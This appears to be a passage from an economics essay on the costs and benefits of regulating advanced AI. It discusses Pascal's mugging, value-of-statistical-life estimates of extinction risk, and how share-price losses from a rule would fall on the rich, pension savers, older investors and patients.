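James Broughel is an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Rules for Robots*, he distrusts this way of reasoning and warns that when extinction is at stake, "almost any cost can appear worth bearing" for a small chance of preventing it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

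Broughel would require supporters of a rule to show that the problem exists and that their solution works. He adds that rules also have victims. By some estimates, European regulation delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years, and many people in poor countries died as a result.

Pascal's mugging requires a reward that can grow without limit, such as trillions of future lives. Using the value of a statistical life avoids this problem because it limits the reward. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or $3.4 billion for the whole country. Jones gets his large numbers without counting future lives, and in his model the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of the main case's 1%.

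The value of a statistical life comes from small, familiar risks, such as those that workers accept for higher pay. Applying it to a 1% chance that everyone dies may overstate what people would give up, because each further sacrifice hurts more. Jones accounts for this and gets 15.8% of GDP in his main case, while a shortcut that ignores it gives 40%. The method may also understate the loss, because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, although many people feel that the first is much worse.

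The trouble is greatest for rules with small effects. Lowering the risk by 0.09 percentage points would justify a $3 trillion loss, but nobody can tell a rule that does this from one that does nothing, or from one that raises the risk by as much through leakage or a badly timed pause. Broughel's demand for evidence is reasonable for such rules. It is less reasonable for a rule that plausibly lowers the risk by several points, because proof that an extinction risk is real could come too late to help.

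Broughel himself accepts that the strictest oversight can make sense when a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. In 2023, he also presumed that signs of trouble would appear before any AI catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a sign.

### Who would lose the money

Rich people would bear most of the loss in share value. The wealthiest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold directly or through funds, while the poorer half own around 1%. Foreign investors hold a good part of the shares that American households don't. Founders and employees of AI companies would lose the largest fraction of their wealth, because so much of it is in one company's shares.

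Pension savers would lose too, including many who never chose to invest in AI, because a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has to hold Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet in proportion to their size. Someone with $200,000 in such a fund lost about $8,800 on 5 November. She bears that loss herself if she has a personal retirement account, but if her employer has promised her a fixed pension, the employer has to cover the shortfall, with taxpayers' money if she is a teacher or a police officer.

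A fall in share prices also affects savers differently by age. A 64-year-old has to sell soon at the lower price, while a 30-year-old will be buying shares for decades and can buy them more cheaply. The younger saver still loses if the rule permanently lowers companies' profits, but she may gain if prices fell only because investors were nervous.

A lower risk of extinction, by contrast, benefits everyone, including people who own no shares. Jones's model suggests that the rich should be most willing to pay for it. An extra dollar does little for them, so they would give up more of their money for the same gain in safety, while poorer people have more reason to accept the risk for the sake of growth. Because the rich also own more shares, the losses from lower company valuations would fall largely on the people most willing to pay for safety.

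Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government could compensate a pension fund for losses from a delay, but not a patient who died a year before the cure. Patients would be much better off under a rule that caps research on stronger models but lets hospitals and drug companies use existing ones than under a rule that restricts both.
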